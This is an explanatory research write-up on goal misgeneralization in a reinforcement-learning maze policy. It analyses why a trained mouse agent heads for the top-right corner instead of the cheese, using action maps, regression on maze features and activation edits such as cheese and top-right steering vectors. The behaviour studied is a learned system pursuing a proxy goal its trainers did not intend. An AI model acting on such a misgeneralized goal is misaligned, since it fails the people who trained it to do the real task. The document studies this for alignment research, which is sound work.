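As training methods improved, or as training included more levels with the cheese away from the corner, the policies succeeded at a greater share of cheese positions. Some policies still failed at certain positions, which the researchers call "blind spots". A low reward at one position doesn't always mean the policy failed, because in this game, unlike the Procgen maze, walls can completely cut the mouse off from the cheese.

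The mouse always starts in the same place in such a map, so the map doesn't show a basin, but one could combine the two kinds of map. In a 25×25 Procgen maze, trying every mouse square with every other square as the cheese position would take 337 × 336 = 113,232 runs of the network, less than a thousandth of the 200 million steps used in training. The results would fully describe the policy for that arrangement of walls.

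### What the arrows hide

The policy gives five probabilities on each square. Because they add up to 1, four can vary freely. An arrow has only two components, so it discards half of this information. Mini and colleagues note this and consider the arrows good enough for judging the mouse's behaviour by eye, but the missing half can matter a lot for questions about end states.

A square can have no visible arrow for different reasons. The policy may be certain to stand still there, which makes the square an end state. It may instead move left or right with probability one half each, so the mouse leaves at once. A policy that had learned nothing and gave all fifteen outputs equal probability would also produce no arrow. It would stand still 7 times in 15 and otherwise move without any preferred direction.

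The mouse's odds of reaching a given place can also differ when the arrows are the same length. Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, five steps from either end, and every arrow points right with length 0.2. If the policy moves right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, the mouse reaches the right end first in 88 percent of runs. If the policy moves right with probability 0.3, left with 0.1, and otherwise stands still, the mouse reaches the right end first in 99.6 percent of runs. The results differ because the odds depend on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the arrow shows only their difference.

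Walls can also make an arrow misleading, because the arrow includes actions that have no effect. In a dead end that opens only to the left, if the policy chooses right with probability 0.9 and left with 0.1, the arrow points right with length 0.8. If it stands still with probability 0.9 and chooses left with 0.1, the arrow points left with length 0.1. Yet the mouse behaves identically in both cases, leaving with probability 0.1 at each step.

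The underlying method avoids these problems, because running the network on every square gives all the probabilities. It is therefore better to calculate end states and basins from those probabilities than to read them off the drawing, particularly near where the mouse stops.

### End states other than the cheese and the corner

The mouse often goes to the top-right region, especially when no cheese is near, but Mini and colleagues concluded that its goals are richer than a combination of getting the cheese and going to the top right. They had expected to find one goal for each, and at first dismissed mazes that didn't fit, such as the one with seed 0, as "exceptions", which they later called a mistake.

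The published examples include at least four kinds of ending:

- The mouse reaches the cheese, and the episode ends.
- The mouse reaches the top-right region and stays there.
- The mouse follows the path towards the corner but stops short of it.
- The mouse settles somewhere else. In one maze in the Mini paper, it settles towards the bottom right.

The last two kinds overlap, because nobody has defined how far from the corner a mouse must stop to count as being somewhere else. It is also unclear how common they are. The course project describes unexpected stops as very rare but gives no figure. The analysis of the large set of test runs divides the runs only by whether the mouse reached the cheese, so the 28.6 percent in which it didn't could include any of the other endings.

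Even the top-right region may contain more than one end state. In a 25×25 maze, the 5×5 block in the corner has nine cells, and walls may divide them into groups that connect only by a route outside the block. A mouse in one group may have a long walk to the corner square. If it stays put, it has reached the region but not the corner. In another maze with the same cheese position, it might stop in a different part of the block.

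As with the CoinRun policy beyond the end wall, the network had little training in what to do after reaching the block. In the larger mazes, the cheese was always in the block, so the network never had to act after getting there and finding no cheese.

An additional end state does not necessarily mean an additional goal. For example, a policy that mostly pushes the mouse up and to the right would get stuck in any dead end where the only way out leads left or down. That one tendency would produce a separate end state in each such dead end. The real network navigates much better than this, since it finds its way through long and winding mazes, but a weaker form of the same tendency could explain some of its stops.

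One could test this explanation by opening the wall above or to the right of where the mouse has stopped. The mouse should move on if walls were holding it there, but stay if something about the place itself attracts it. The result would need careful interpretation because opening a wall also changes the image, which might change the policy's output on every square.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects in 8×8 mazes, then tested them in mazes with two objects. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Recording the runs that reach neither object separately is more informative than counting every run that misses the intended object as one that reached the other.

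An agent that has reached neither object after 200 steps may have settled somewhere, or it may be wandering and about to reach one. With a longer limit, the wandering agent will probably reach an object and the settled one probably won't. So the share of runs that reach neither object depends on the step limit as well as on the policy.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small invented maze shows how much difference the time limit can make. It has a junction *J* with square *a* on the side of the cheese and square *b* on the side of the corner. The cheese is next to *a*, and the corner is next to *b*. The policy moves the mouse with these probabilities:

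| From | Towards the cheese | Towards the corner |
|---|---|---|
| *J* | 0.4 (to *a*) | 0.6 (to *b*) |
| *a* | 0.6 (to the cheese) | 0.4 (to *J*) |
| *b* | 0.1 (to *J*) | 0.9 (to the corner) |

Suppose first that a run ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the cheese or the corner. With *h* again the chance of reaching the cheese first, averaging over the next squares gives:

*h*(*J*) = 0.4 *h*(*a*) + 0.6 *h*(*b*)

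*h*(*a*) = 0.6 + 0.4 *h*(*J*)

*h*(*b*) = 0.1 *h*(*J*)

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives *h*(*J*) = 0.24 + 0.22 *h*(*J*), so *h*(*J*) = 0.24 / 0.78 = 0.308. Therefore *h*(*a*) = 0.723 and *h*(*b*) = 0.031. The basin of the cheese contains *a* and the cheese, and the basin of the corner contains *J*, *b* and the corner.

The mouse's chance of getting the cheese from *J* is lower than its 0.4 probability of stepping towards the cheese, because it can turn back after the first step, and it turns back from *a* four times as often as from *b*. Looking only at the action probabilities at the junction would therefore overestimate how often the mouse gets the cheese.

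The normalized path probability gives yet another result. The direct path from *J* to the cheese has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and its square root is 0.49. The direct path to the corner has probability 0.54, and its square root is 0.73. These square roots add up to more than 1, so they can't be the chances of two competing outcomes.

Now suppose that reaching the corner doesn't end the run and only reaching the cheese does, as in the real maze. At each step in the corner, the mouse stays there with probability 0.98 and steps back to *b* with probability 0.02.

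Let *T* be the average number of steps to the cheese. The mouse stays in the corner for 1 / 0.02 = 50 steps on average before it leaves, so

*T*(corner) = 50 + *T*(*b*)

*T*(*b*) = 1 + 0.9 *T*(corner) + 0.1 *T*(*J*)

*T*(*J*) = 1 + 0.4 *T*(*a*) + 0.6 *T*(*b*)

*T*(*a*) = 1 + 0.4 *T*(*J*)

On average, the mouse takes 1,666 steps to reach the cheese from the corner, 1,616 from *b*, 1,156 from *J* and 463 from *a*. The corner is only four steps from the cheese, but each time the mouse leaves it for *b*, its chance of reaching the cheese before returning to the corner is only 0.031. A mouse that starts in the corner therefore makes about 32.5 visits there on average, and at 50 steps per visit it spends 1,625 of the 1,666 steps in the corner.

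Such an average can be misleading. From *a*, 60 percent of mice reach the cheese on their first step, but the average is 463 steps because a minority go into the corner and stay away from the cheese for well over a thousand.

The next table shows how many mice that start at *J* have reached the cheese when the run stops:

| Length of run | Reached the cheese |
|---|---|
| 20 steps | 31% |
| 200 steps | 38% |
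| 500 steps | 49% |
| 1,000 steps | 62% |
| 5,000 steps | 97% |

Nearly all the others are in the corner. With a limit of 200 steps, as in Brown and Young's tests, an observer would see two attractors and conclude that *J* is in the corner's basin. *J* changes basins at a limit of about 550 steps, and with a limit of 1,000, most runs from *J* end at the cheese. At about 1,150 steps, even a mouse that starts in the corner is more likely than not to have reached the cheese, so the corner no longer has a basin. With a limit of 5,000 steps, an observer would see the cheese as the only attractor, with a long delay before the mouse reaches it.

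The same policy can therefore have one or two attractors in the same maze, depending on how long researchers watch it, and those who use different time limits may disagree about the number.

For the real network, the answer depends on how likely the mouse is to step away from the corner, which is hard to judge from an arrow. Suppose the corner in the example opens only downwards and the policy chooses up with probability 0.98 and down with probability 0.02. The arrow there has length 0.96. If the probabilities were 0.998 and 0.002, the arrow would have length 0.996 and look almost the same on a map, but the average time from the corner to the cheese would rise from 1,666 steps to about 16,300.

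## Statistics of the choice between cheese and corner

An action map describes only one maze, so Mini and colleagues ran the policy once from the usual start in each of thousands of mazes to find which features of a maze predict where the mouse ends up. Their analysis centres on the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

### A small example

In this example, the squares of a 7×7 maze are numbered by column and row, from (0, 0) at the bottom left to (6, 6) at the top right. The path from the start goes up to (0, 2) and then right to the decision square at (2, 2), where it forks. One corridor goes up to (2, 6) and then right to the top-right corner. The other goes right to (6, 2) and then down to the cheese at (6, 0).

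From the decision square, the corner is 8 steps away and the cheese is 6. In a straight line, the cheese is about 4.5 squares from the decision square and 6 from the corner. Walking from the cheese to the corner takes 14 steps, which is 6 plus 8. In every maze with a decision square, the walking distance from the cheese to the corner is the sum of their distances from that square, because the only route between them passes through it.

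### The runs and the features

Mini and colleagues used 5,239 runs kept from 10,000 random mazes. In each of these runs, the maze had a decision square and the cheese was outside the top-right 5×5 block. Always predicting "cheese" is right in 71.4 percent of the runs, so a feature of the maze is informative only if it allows better predictions than that.

Ten of the eleven features tried are distances between two places, measured in steps or in a straight line. The eleventh is the straight-line distance from the bottom-left corner of the whole 25×25 grid to the cheese, a crude measure of how far up and to the right the cheese is.

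They used logistic regression, which adds up the features with a weight (coefficient) for each and converts the total into a probability:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

probability of cheese = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A negative coefficient on a distance means the predicted chance of reaching the cheese falls as that distance grows. The team also used regularization, a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty keeps coefficients small and sets a coefficient to exactly zero if its feature improves the fit too little.

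Each model was fitted on 80 percent of the mazes and tested on the other 20 percent. A prediction counted as correct if the model assigned the higher probability to the outcome that occurred. The results are averages over different random splits.

### One feature at a time

| Feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right 5×5, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% |
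| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to top-right 5×5, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to corner, steps | 73.2% |
| *Always predict cheese* | *71.4%* |
| Cheese to bottom left of grid, straight line | 71.3% |
| Decision square to corner, straight line | 71.2% |
| Decision square to corner, steps | 70.9% |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5, steps | 70.8% |
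| Decision square to top-right 5×5, straight line | 70.8% |

The six features that beat the baseline are all distances from the cheese. Their coefficients are all negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese is far from the decision square or from the corner. The distance from the decision square to the corner doesn't beat the baseline on its own.

The cheese's distance from the corner affects the mouse's choice even though the cheese is never on the way to the corner in these mazes. Mini and colleagues show a pair of mazes in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese close to the corner but doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from it. The second piece is also closer to the mouse's route in a straight line, so neither measure of distance from the route explains the difference.

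### The three-feature model

The team's main model uses three features and is right in 82.4 percent of mazes:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner (coefficient −1.405)
- the path length from the decision square to the cheese (−0.577)
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese (−0.516)

The constant term *b*₀ is 1.355. Mini and colleagues must have rescaled the distances. The cheese in these mazes is always at least five squares from the corner, so at −1.405 per square the model would never predict that the mouse reaches it, but the mouse did in most of these mazes. They don't state how they rescaled the distances, so the coefficients can't be converted into a change in probability for each extra square. They rely on the coefficients' signs and the stability of those signs, and they warn against relying on the sizes.

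The model reduces the share of wrong predictions from 28.6 to 17.6 percent. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the policy chooses its actions at random. If the mouse had an 80 percent chance of reaching the cheese in every maze, even a perfect model would be wrong in 20 percent of them. One run per maze isn't enough to separate this randomness from the effect of features that the model leaves out, and ten runs per maze would have helped.

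Mini and colleagues infer from the model's success that the choice of goal depends on the maze and isn't random. The first claim is well supported, at least for where the policy ends up. But where it ends up can depend on the maze even if what it favours stays the same, as the effect of path length shows.

Suppose a policy moves the mouse from the decision square into each branch with probability one half. On every later square in either branch, the mouse steps onward with probability 0.6 and back with probability 0.4. The corner is 20 steps away. If the cheese is also 20 steps away, the mouse reaches it first in half of all runs. If the cheese is 2 steps away, the mouse reaches it first in 64 percent. A regression on these runs would give path length to the cheese a negative coefficient, even though the policy has no preference for nearby cheese.

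### The multicollinearity objection

An earlier version of the analysis used four features and reached 83.3 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 69.1 percent. The fourth feature was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. Its coefficient was positive, so the mouse seemed more likely to take the cheese when the decision square was further from that region. Mini and colleagues had expected a negative coefficient, which they found when they used this feature alone.

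A reader warned that coefficients are unreliable when features are strongly correlated, a problem called multicollinearity. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, the data provide little information about how much each contributes to their joint effect, and even the signs of their coefficients can be misleading.

The usual measure of overlap between features is the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. Among the six successful features, the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right had factors of about 108, because they are almost the same measurement. The other four had factors between 5 and 8.

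Restricting the model to three features removes most of the collinearity. The distance from the cheese to the corner then has a variance inflation factor of only 1.05. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are still strongly correlated (0.886), with variance inflation factors of about 4.65, so the standard error of each of their coefficients is roughly twice what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

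Mini and colleagues chose these three features because their coefficients had stable signs. When they fitted a model with all six successful features on 2,000 random splits of the data, only these three coefficients always kept the same sign. (The paper's table prints one of them as +0.523, but an earlier version has −0.523, which fits the text.) The three also kept their signs in 200 regressions on random subsets of the six features. When the team drew subsets from a larger set of features, the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times.

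The 2,000 splits are weaker evidence than 2,000 independent samples would be, because they all come from the same 5,239 runs and any two training sets share about 80 percent of their mazes. Signs that stay the same across the splits show that no small group of mazes produced the result, but a chance pattern in the whole sample would also appear in every split.

The stability test can also reject a real effect. The team treated a change in the sign of a feature's coefficient between models as a reason not to interpret that feature. The number of steps from the cheese to the corner has a negative coefficient when it is the only feature and a positive one, about 1.1, when added to the three-feature model. Yet adding it raises that model's accuracy from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, as high as with all six features.

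The path from the cheese to the corner consists of the path from the cheese to the decision square and the path from there to the corner. The model already includes the length of the first part, so the positive coefficient means that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the second part is longer. One would expect this if distance makes the corner less attractive, as it does the cheese. Another reader had suggested the same explanation for the puzzling fourth feature in the earlier analysis. Maze size could also play a part, since long walks to the corner occur only in large mazes.

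### Dropping features and editing mazes

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both distances from decision square to cheese | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Cheese to corner, and path length from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, and straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, so this feature contains information that the others lack. Removing either of the other two lowers accuracy much less, by 0.7 points for the straight-line distance and 0.5 for the path length, because the two provide mostly the same information. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point. Comparing models on the same mazes cancels some of that error, but the differences are still small.

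A second batch of 10,000 runs was a better test. Most of the results held, but dropping the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese no longer reduced accuracy.

The team also edited mazes by hand, moving walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. This reliably lowered the policy's probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square. Because this probability measures a single step instead of a whole run, the extra chances to turn back on a longer path can't explain the drop. The policy itself responds to path length, or to something in the image that changes with it.

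Mazes that change only the straight-line distance are harder to make, and the team had mixed results with the few it tried. It was confident that the path length and the distance from the cheese to the corner affect the choice, but only weakly believed that the straight-line distance from the decision square has a separate effect. The paper's main text makes a stronger claim, describing the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual proximity. The failed replication in the second batch favours the more cautious view.

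### The networks trained with other cheese regions

Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-feature model to the other networks in the series, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 networks, which didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block.

| *n* | Cheese to corner, straight line | Decision square to cheese, steps | Decision square to cheese, straight line |
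|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | 0.150 |
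| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The coefficients for path length and for the distance from the cheese to the corner are negative in all thirteen networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. It is largest in the *n* = 5 network, which the team studied most closely, so conclusions from that network alone would probably overstate the importance of straight-line distance.

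The *n* = 5 row also illustrates the multicollinearity problem. The coefficients for path length and straight-line distance were −0.577 and −0.516 in the large sample, and are −0.348 and −0.745 here. Both pairs add up to −1.093. If the team scaled the distances the same way both times, the data determine the joint effect of the two distances well but barely determine how much of it comes from each.

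The distance from the cheese to the corner still matters at *n* = 15, where the cheese could be almost anywhere in many of the training mazes. For the larger values of *n*, however, the test mazes include cheese both inside and outside the region used in training, so part of the coefficient on this distance may reflect a drop in success at the edge of that region instead of a steady decline.

### Several drives or one utility function?

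Mini and colleagues interpret these results using shard theory. In this theory, reinforcement learning builds up several separate influences on behaviour, called shards, and each is strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward. In training, the cheese was always near the corner, and the decision square was almost always inside the 5×5 block too. Moves towards cheese therefore earned reward when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. On this view, the influence that leads to the cheese is now stronger when the cheese is close to either the mouse or the corner, while another influence leads to the top right.

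Their main argument against a simpler description concerns straight-line distance. Suppose an agent assigns a fixed value *V* to the cheese and a fixed value *W* to the corner, and discounts both by a factor γ for each step of delay. It prefers the cheese if

γ^(steps to cheese) · *V* > γ^(steps to corner) · *W*.

Straight-line distances don't appear in this condition, so they shouldn't affect the choice once the path lengths are known.

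Even the effect of path length is hard to explain with the discount used in training, which was only 0.1 percent per step. If the corner were worth 10 percent less than the cheese, the agent would choose the cheese unless it was at least 106 steps further away than the corner. No maze smaller than 15×15 has a path that long. Such an agent would make the same choice in nearly every maze, but the real network does not.

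This argument rules out only one utility function. The team described a possible replacement that gives the agent some value at every step for being near the top right and a fixed bonus for touching the cheese. The agent discounts future value and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. It would treat the cheese as a detour on the way to the corner, and it would lose little value by making a detour close to the corner. The team doubted that this function would predict the runs well but had not tried it.

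In the two mazes with detours of four and two squares, going there and back adds eight and four steps respectively. If we ignore discounting over so few steps, this proposal requires an agent that makes only the longer detour to lose less than half as much per step near the corner as it does further away. That is possible if the value of being near the corner falls off gradually with distance, but not if nearly all the value lies in the corner itself.

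A more general objection is that a policy sensitive to several distances could still be optimal for some reward function. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, accepted this but replied that one can find such a function for almost any behaviour after seeing it. He thought a description should be judged by what it predicts beforehand. By that standard, shard theory has a mixed record here. Before the project, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance has an effect beyond that of path length, and this turned out to be the least secure of the three results.

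Turner has a stronger argument based on the training setup. People often describe goal misgeneralization as a choice between goals that earn full reward in training. "Go to the corner" is such a goal for the network trained with the cheese exactly in the corner, but "go to the top-right 5×5" is not one for the *n* = 5 network. In a large maze, the block can contain up to 17 open squares, and a mouse that has reached it still has to find the cheese. The network learned to do so in nearly every training episode, so it must have learned more than just going to the block.

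Turner concludes that the network has several goals, and that some of them would not earn full reward in training if pursued alone. The argument rules out the simplest single goals. "Go to the block, then find the cheese in it" would earn full reward in training, but a mouse with that goal would pass by most of the cheese that this mouse takes elsewhere. "Always go to the cheese" would also earn full reward, but it doesn't fit the 28.6 percent of runs that fail. The network could still be following a single conditional rule, such as going to the cheese if it is close enough and otherwise going to the block to look for it. Whether that counts as one goal or two is partly a matter of wording.

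Other critics expected the mixture to disappear with better training. One predicted that a slight change, such as also placing cheese in a block at the bottom right, would produce a network that nearly always finds the cheese. The critic also gave even odds that a more advanced algorithm that learns a model of the game would succeed in more than 90 percent of the test mazes. Turner disagreed, arguing that the network was not too weak for the task. A version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training, and networks that the team retrained behaved much like the original. But he thought that scattering the training cheese over 25 squares throughout the maze might produce a network closer to a general cheese-finder.

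In later experiments with their grid game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training still produced corner-seeking policies when 1 percent of the training levels had the cheese away from the corner. Preventing this took about 10 percent of levels, so changing the training levels does work, as the critic expected, but only if the change is large enough. These experiments used the same kind of network and learning algorithm as Langosco's team did, so they don't test the prediction about more advanced algorithms.

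The best recent evidence for a utility-like description comes from agents choosing between two objects. Brown and Young fitted one score per object for each agent, assuming that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. In 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training required the agents' choices to be this consistent.

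This doesn't contradict the maze statistics, because each of those preferences is an average over 100 mazes. The effects of distance cancel out in the average, so an agent could have a stable overall ranking of objects and still choose by distance in any particular maze. The scores also compare only objects with each other, not an object with a place.

### What one square per maze leaves out

The regression can at best show which basin contains the decision square. In the 7×7 example, if that square belongs to the corner's basin, so does the whole path from it to the corner. But five squares lie between the decision square and the cheese, and the cheese's basin could include none, some or all of them. Policies that differ in this way could produce the same runs from the starting square.

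The coefficients compare decision squares in different mazes, which also differ in their walls and in where the cheese lies. They do not measure the effect of walking towards the cheese within one maze, where the mouse's distance from the cheese changes while the cheese's distance from the corner stays the same. They therefore do not give a range within which cheese attracts the mouse. The maze in which the mouse leaves for the corner from only three squares away shows that this range can be very short.

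The regression also can't show whether the policy's priorities stay the same as the mouse moves. Mini and colleagues suspected that the priorities change, and that this would count against describing the policy with a utility function. Heading for the corner from one square and the cheese from another isn't enough to show such a change, because an agent that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner may do the same if the second square is closer to the cheese.

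However, such an agent should never turn back, because each step towards the cheese also takes it further from the corner, which strengthens its reason to continue. The path between the two should therefore have a single dividing point, with the preferred moves leading to the cheese on one side and to the corner on the other. If the preferred moves on two neighbouring squares point towards each other, the mouse ends up between its two supposed goals, and no fixed pair of values for those goals can explain this. This may be what happens in the mazes where the mouse stops short of the corner, unless the place where it stops has a value of its own.

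## Changing activations inside the maze network

The statistics link features of a maze to where the mouse ends up, but they don't show what inside the network causes this. Looking at activations alone doesn't show it either, because an activation can track the cheese closely without affecting the mouse's moves. For example, the actor and critic share most of the network, so a channel that tracks the cheese might affect only the critic's estimate of future reward.

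Researchers can change an activation while the network runs and keep the walls, the cheese and the weights the same. If the mouse then ends up somewhere else, that activation affects where it goes. The edit changes the action probabilities, so the mouse follows a new Markov chain that may have different end states.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues studied a layer about halfway through the *n* = 5 network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, which makes 32,768 activations. Each grid covers the whole image, so one activation corresponds to a patch about 1.6 maze squares wide.

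The team moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose positive activations moved with it. Channel 55, the first they noticed, has positive activations near the cheese and slightly negative ones elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse a little less likely to go for the cheese in dozens of mazes, with no other visible effect. The effect was probably small because other channels carry much the same information.

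To test whether the eleven channels really convey the cheese's location, the team replaced their activations with ones from another maze:

1. Generate a second maze with different walls and the cheese either in the same place or somewhere else.
2. Run the network on the second maze and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the original maze, but overwrite those channels with the saved values partway through.
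4. Let the remaining layers calculate the action probabilities as usual.

If the channels carry only the cheese's location, overwriting them with values from another maze should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both. Across 200 mazes, overwriting them changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 percent when it was in a different place. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the 11 percent shows that the channels also carry other information that affects the mouse.

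The 40 percent is harder to judge on its own. The old and new cheese locations are often down the same corridor, so moving the cheese leaves the best action at the decision square unchanged. The natural comparison is how often the top action changes when the real cheese is moved to the same places.

When the saved activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that location, but when the cheese had been in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The regression showed that real cheese is also less likely to draw the mouse when it is far from the top-right corner.

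A second measurement gave weaker results. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and did the same for eleven randomly chosen channels:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected, but most of these channels' effect remains even when the location is the same. Mini and colleagues would expect a larger difference if their hypothesis were entirely right, though they suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse in general.

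An average over squares is also a poor measure of where runs end. A large change at one junction can send the mouse to a different end state, while small changes on a hundred other squares make no difference. One reader suggested comparing the long-run distributions of the Markov chains instead. In a maze with cheese, the literal long-run distributions would always be the same, because every run eventually reaches the cheese. Comparing where the mouse is after 500 steps, or the values of *h*(*s*), before and after the edit would avoid this problem.

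### Retargeting the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues then tried to choose the mouse's destination. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to the target square, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the target, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The team had chosen 5.5 by hand on one maze.

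To measure success, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and calculated the normalized path probability for every possible target. This is the typical probability per step along the direct path from the start to that target.

In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average probability of 0.647 for a correct step, taken over all targets. Editing all eleven channels, by setting one activation in each to +1.0, raised the average to 0.695. This difference compounds over a path. If every step had the average probability, the mouse would complete a 20-step path without a wrong move about four times as often with all eleven channels edited, though still only about 7 times in 10,000.

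The edit succeeds less often the farther the target lies from the path between the start and the top-right corner. A member of the team guessed, without calculating the rates, that in the largest mazes the edit would work about half the time for targets in the top left and 14 percent of the time for targets in the bottom right.

This is what we would expect if the edit adds a pull towards the target without removing the pull towards the corner. To reach a target far from the corner route, the mouse has to leave that route and keep moving away from it, so the two pulls conflict over more squares. Training also did little to reinforce following a cheese signal in such places, because in large training mazes the cheese was never there. Still, at every distance from the corner route, the edit raised the average path probability above that of the unmodified network.

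Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they didn't find. That is plausible, since they picked the eleven channels by eye at a single layer. But the edit is also a crude imitation of cheese, because it changes only one value in each channel, while real cheese produces a pattern of values. Copying the complete patterns of the eleven channels from a maze with cheese at the target would show how much of the gap comes from missing channels and how much from the crude edit.

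The path probability also covers only the steps up to the target. There is no cheese there to end the episode, so the target is an attractor only if the edited network keeps the mouse nearby after it arrives. A high path probability is therefore evidence of a route to the target, while the action map around the target shows whether the mouse stays.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar experiment that tested behaviour over whole episodes, in a game with boxes and target squares. The agent normally took the shorter of two routes to the region with the boxes. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the agent's plans, then changed its route by adding vectors from these classifiers to its activations. To check that the content of the edit mattered as well as its size, they also added vectors of similar size from randomly generated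 classifiers.

### The cheese vector

Another way to edit the network is to run it on two images that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. For the cheese vector, the images show the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start in both. Turner illustrates this with an imaginary layer of two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is

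(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

The team subtracts this vector from the activations on every square the mouse visits. On the start square, this trivially gives the activations without cheese: (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). On other squares, the result is only approximate. Suppose the activations on a later square are (2, 5) with cheese and (1, 3.5) without. Subtracting (1, 1) from (2, 5) gives (1, 4), which is close to (1, 3.5).

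Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square. In several mazes, the action map became the same as if the cheese weren't there, though in a few it didn't. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

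A cheese vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of the same place, even when the walls are different. It has no effect when the cheese is somewhere else. The vector therefore seems to represent where the cheese is, not that cheese is worth getting. One reader argued that subtracting the cheese from the image itself would erase it, so the same subtraction should work at any layer where the network is still mainly identifying what the image contains.

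Turner repeated the experiment on the networks trained with other cheese regions. It worked for all of them except *n* = 1, which ignores the cheese anyway. The *n* = 2 result was ambiguous, though, because that network rarely goes to the cheese. In one maze, subtracting the vector made the *n* = 7 network move the mouse away from the cheese, so the subtraction can do more than cancel the attraction.

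### The top-right vector

The top-right vector came from an observation by Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme top-right corner. Turner therefore ran the network on a maze with such a path added and on the original maze, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Both mazes had the mouse at the start and the cheese in the same place.

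Adding this vector increased the probability of moving towards the corner at the decision square. In some mazes, it also changed where the mouse stopped. In the maze with seed 0, the unmodified mouse stopped in a dead end below the corner, but with the vector added it went to the corner. Since the walls stayed the same, this is direct evidence that the stopping place depends on the network's activations as well as on the walls.

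In the same maze, adding half the vector had only a minor effect, and adding five times the vector had little more effect than adding it once. At twenty times, the policy broke down and favoured moving down or left. In one small maze, adding the vector had no effect.

The top-right vector often transfers between mazes, but not always with the intended effect. A vector from a small maze attracted the mouse to the centre of a larger one, which a general instruction to go to the top right should not do. The vector may instead mark a particular region of the image, much as the cheese vector does.

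### Why each vector works in only one direction

Subtracting the cheese vector has a strong effect, but adding it does almost nothing. The top-right vector works when added but not when subtracted. Turner could not explain either result.

Grietzer suggested that adding the cheese vector has no effect because the network already detects the cheese. Similarly, subtracting the top-right vector could have no effect because an ordinary maze has no added path to the extreme corner, so there is no signal for one to remove. This is possible because many of the network's units output zero for any negative input. Lowering such a unit's input from 0 to −1 doesn't change its output, but raising it from 0 to 1 does.

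If this explanation is right, adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should draw the mouse to the empty square where the cheese would have been. Subtracting the top-right vector in the maze with the added path should weaken the pull towards the corner. Both predictions must hold on the start square, because the subtraction is exact there, but they could fail on other squares.

The asymmetries fit better with two separate pulls than with a single setting that trades off the cheese against the corner. The pull towards the top right would be present by default, while the pull towards the cheese would depend on the network detecting it. Removing the cheese signal would then leave the mouse heading for the top right, still able to navigate. If there were a single setting, adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector should have made the mouse seek the cheese more, but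 neither did.

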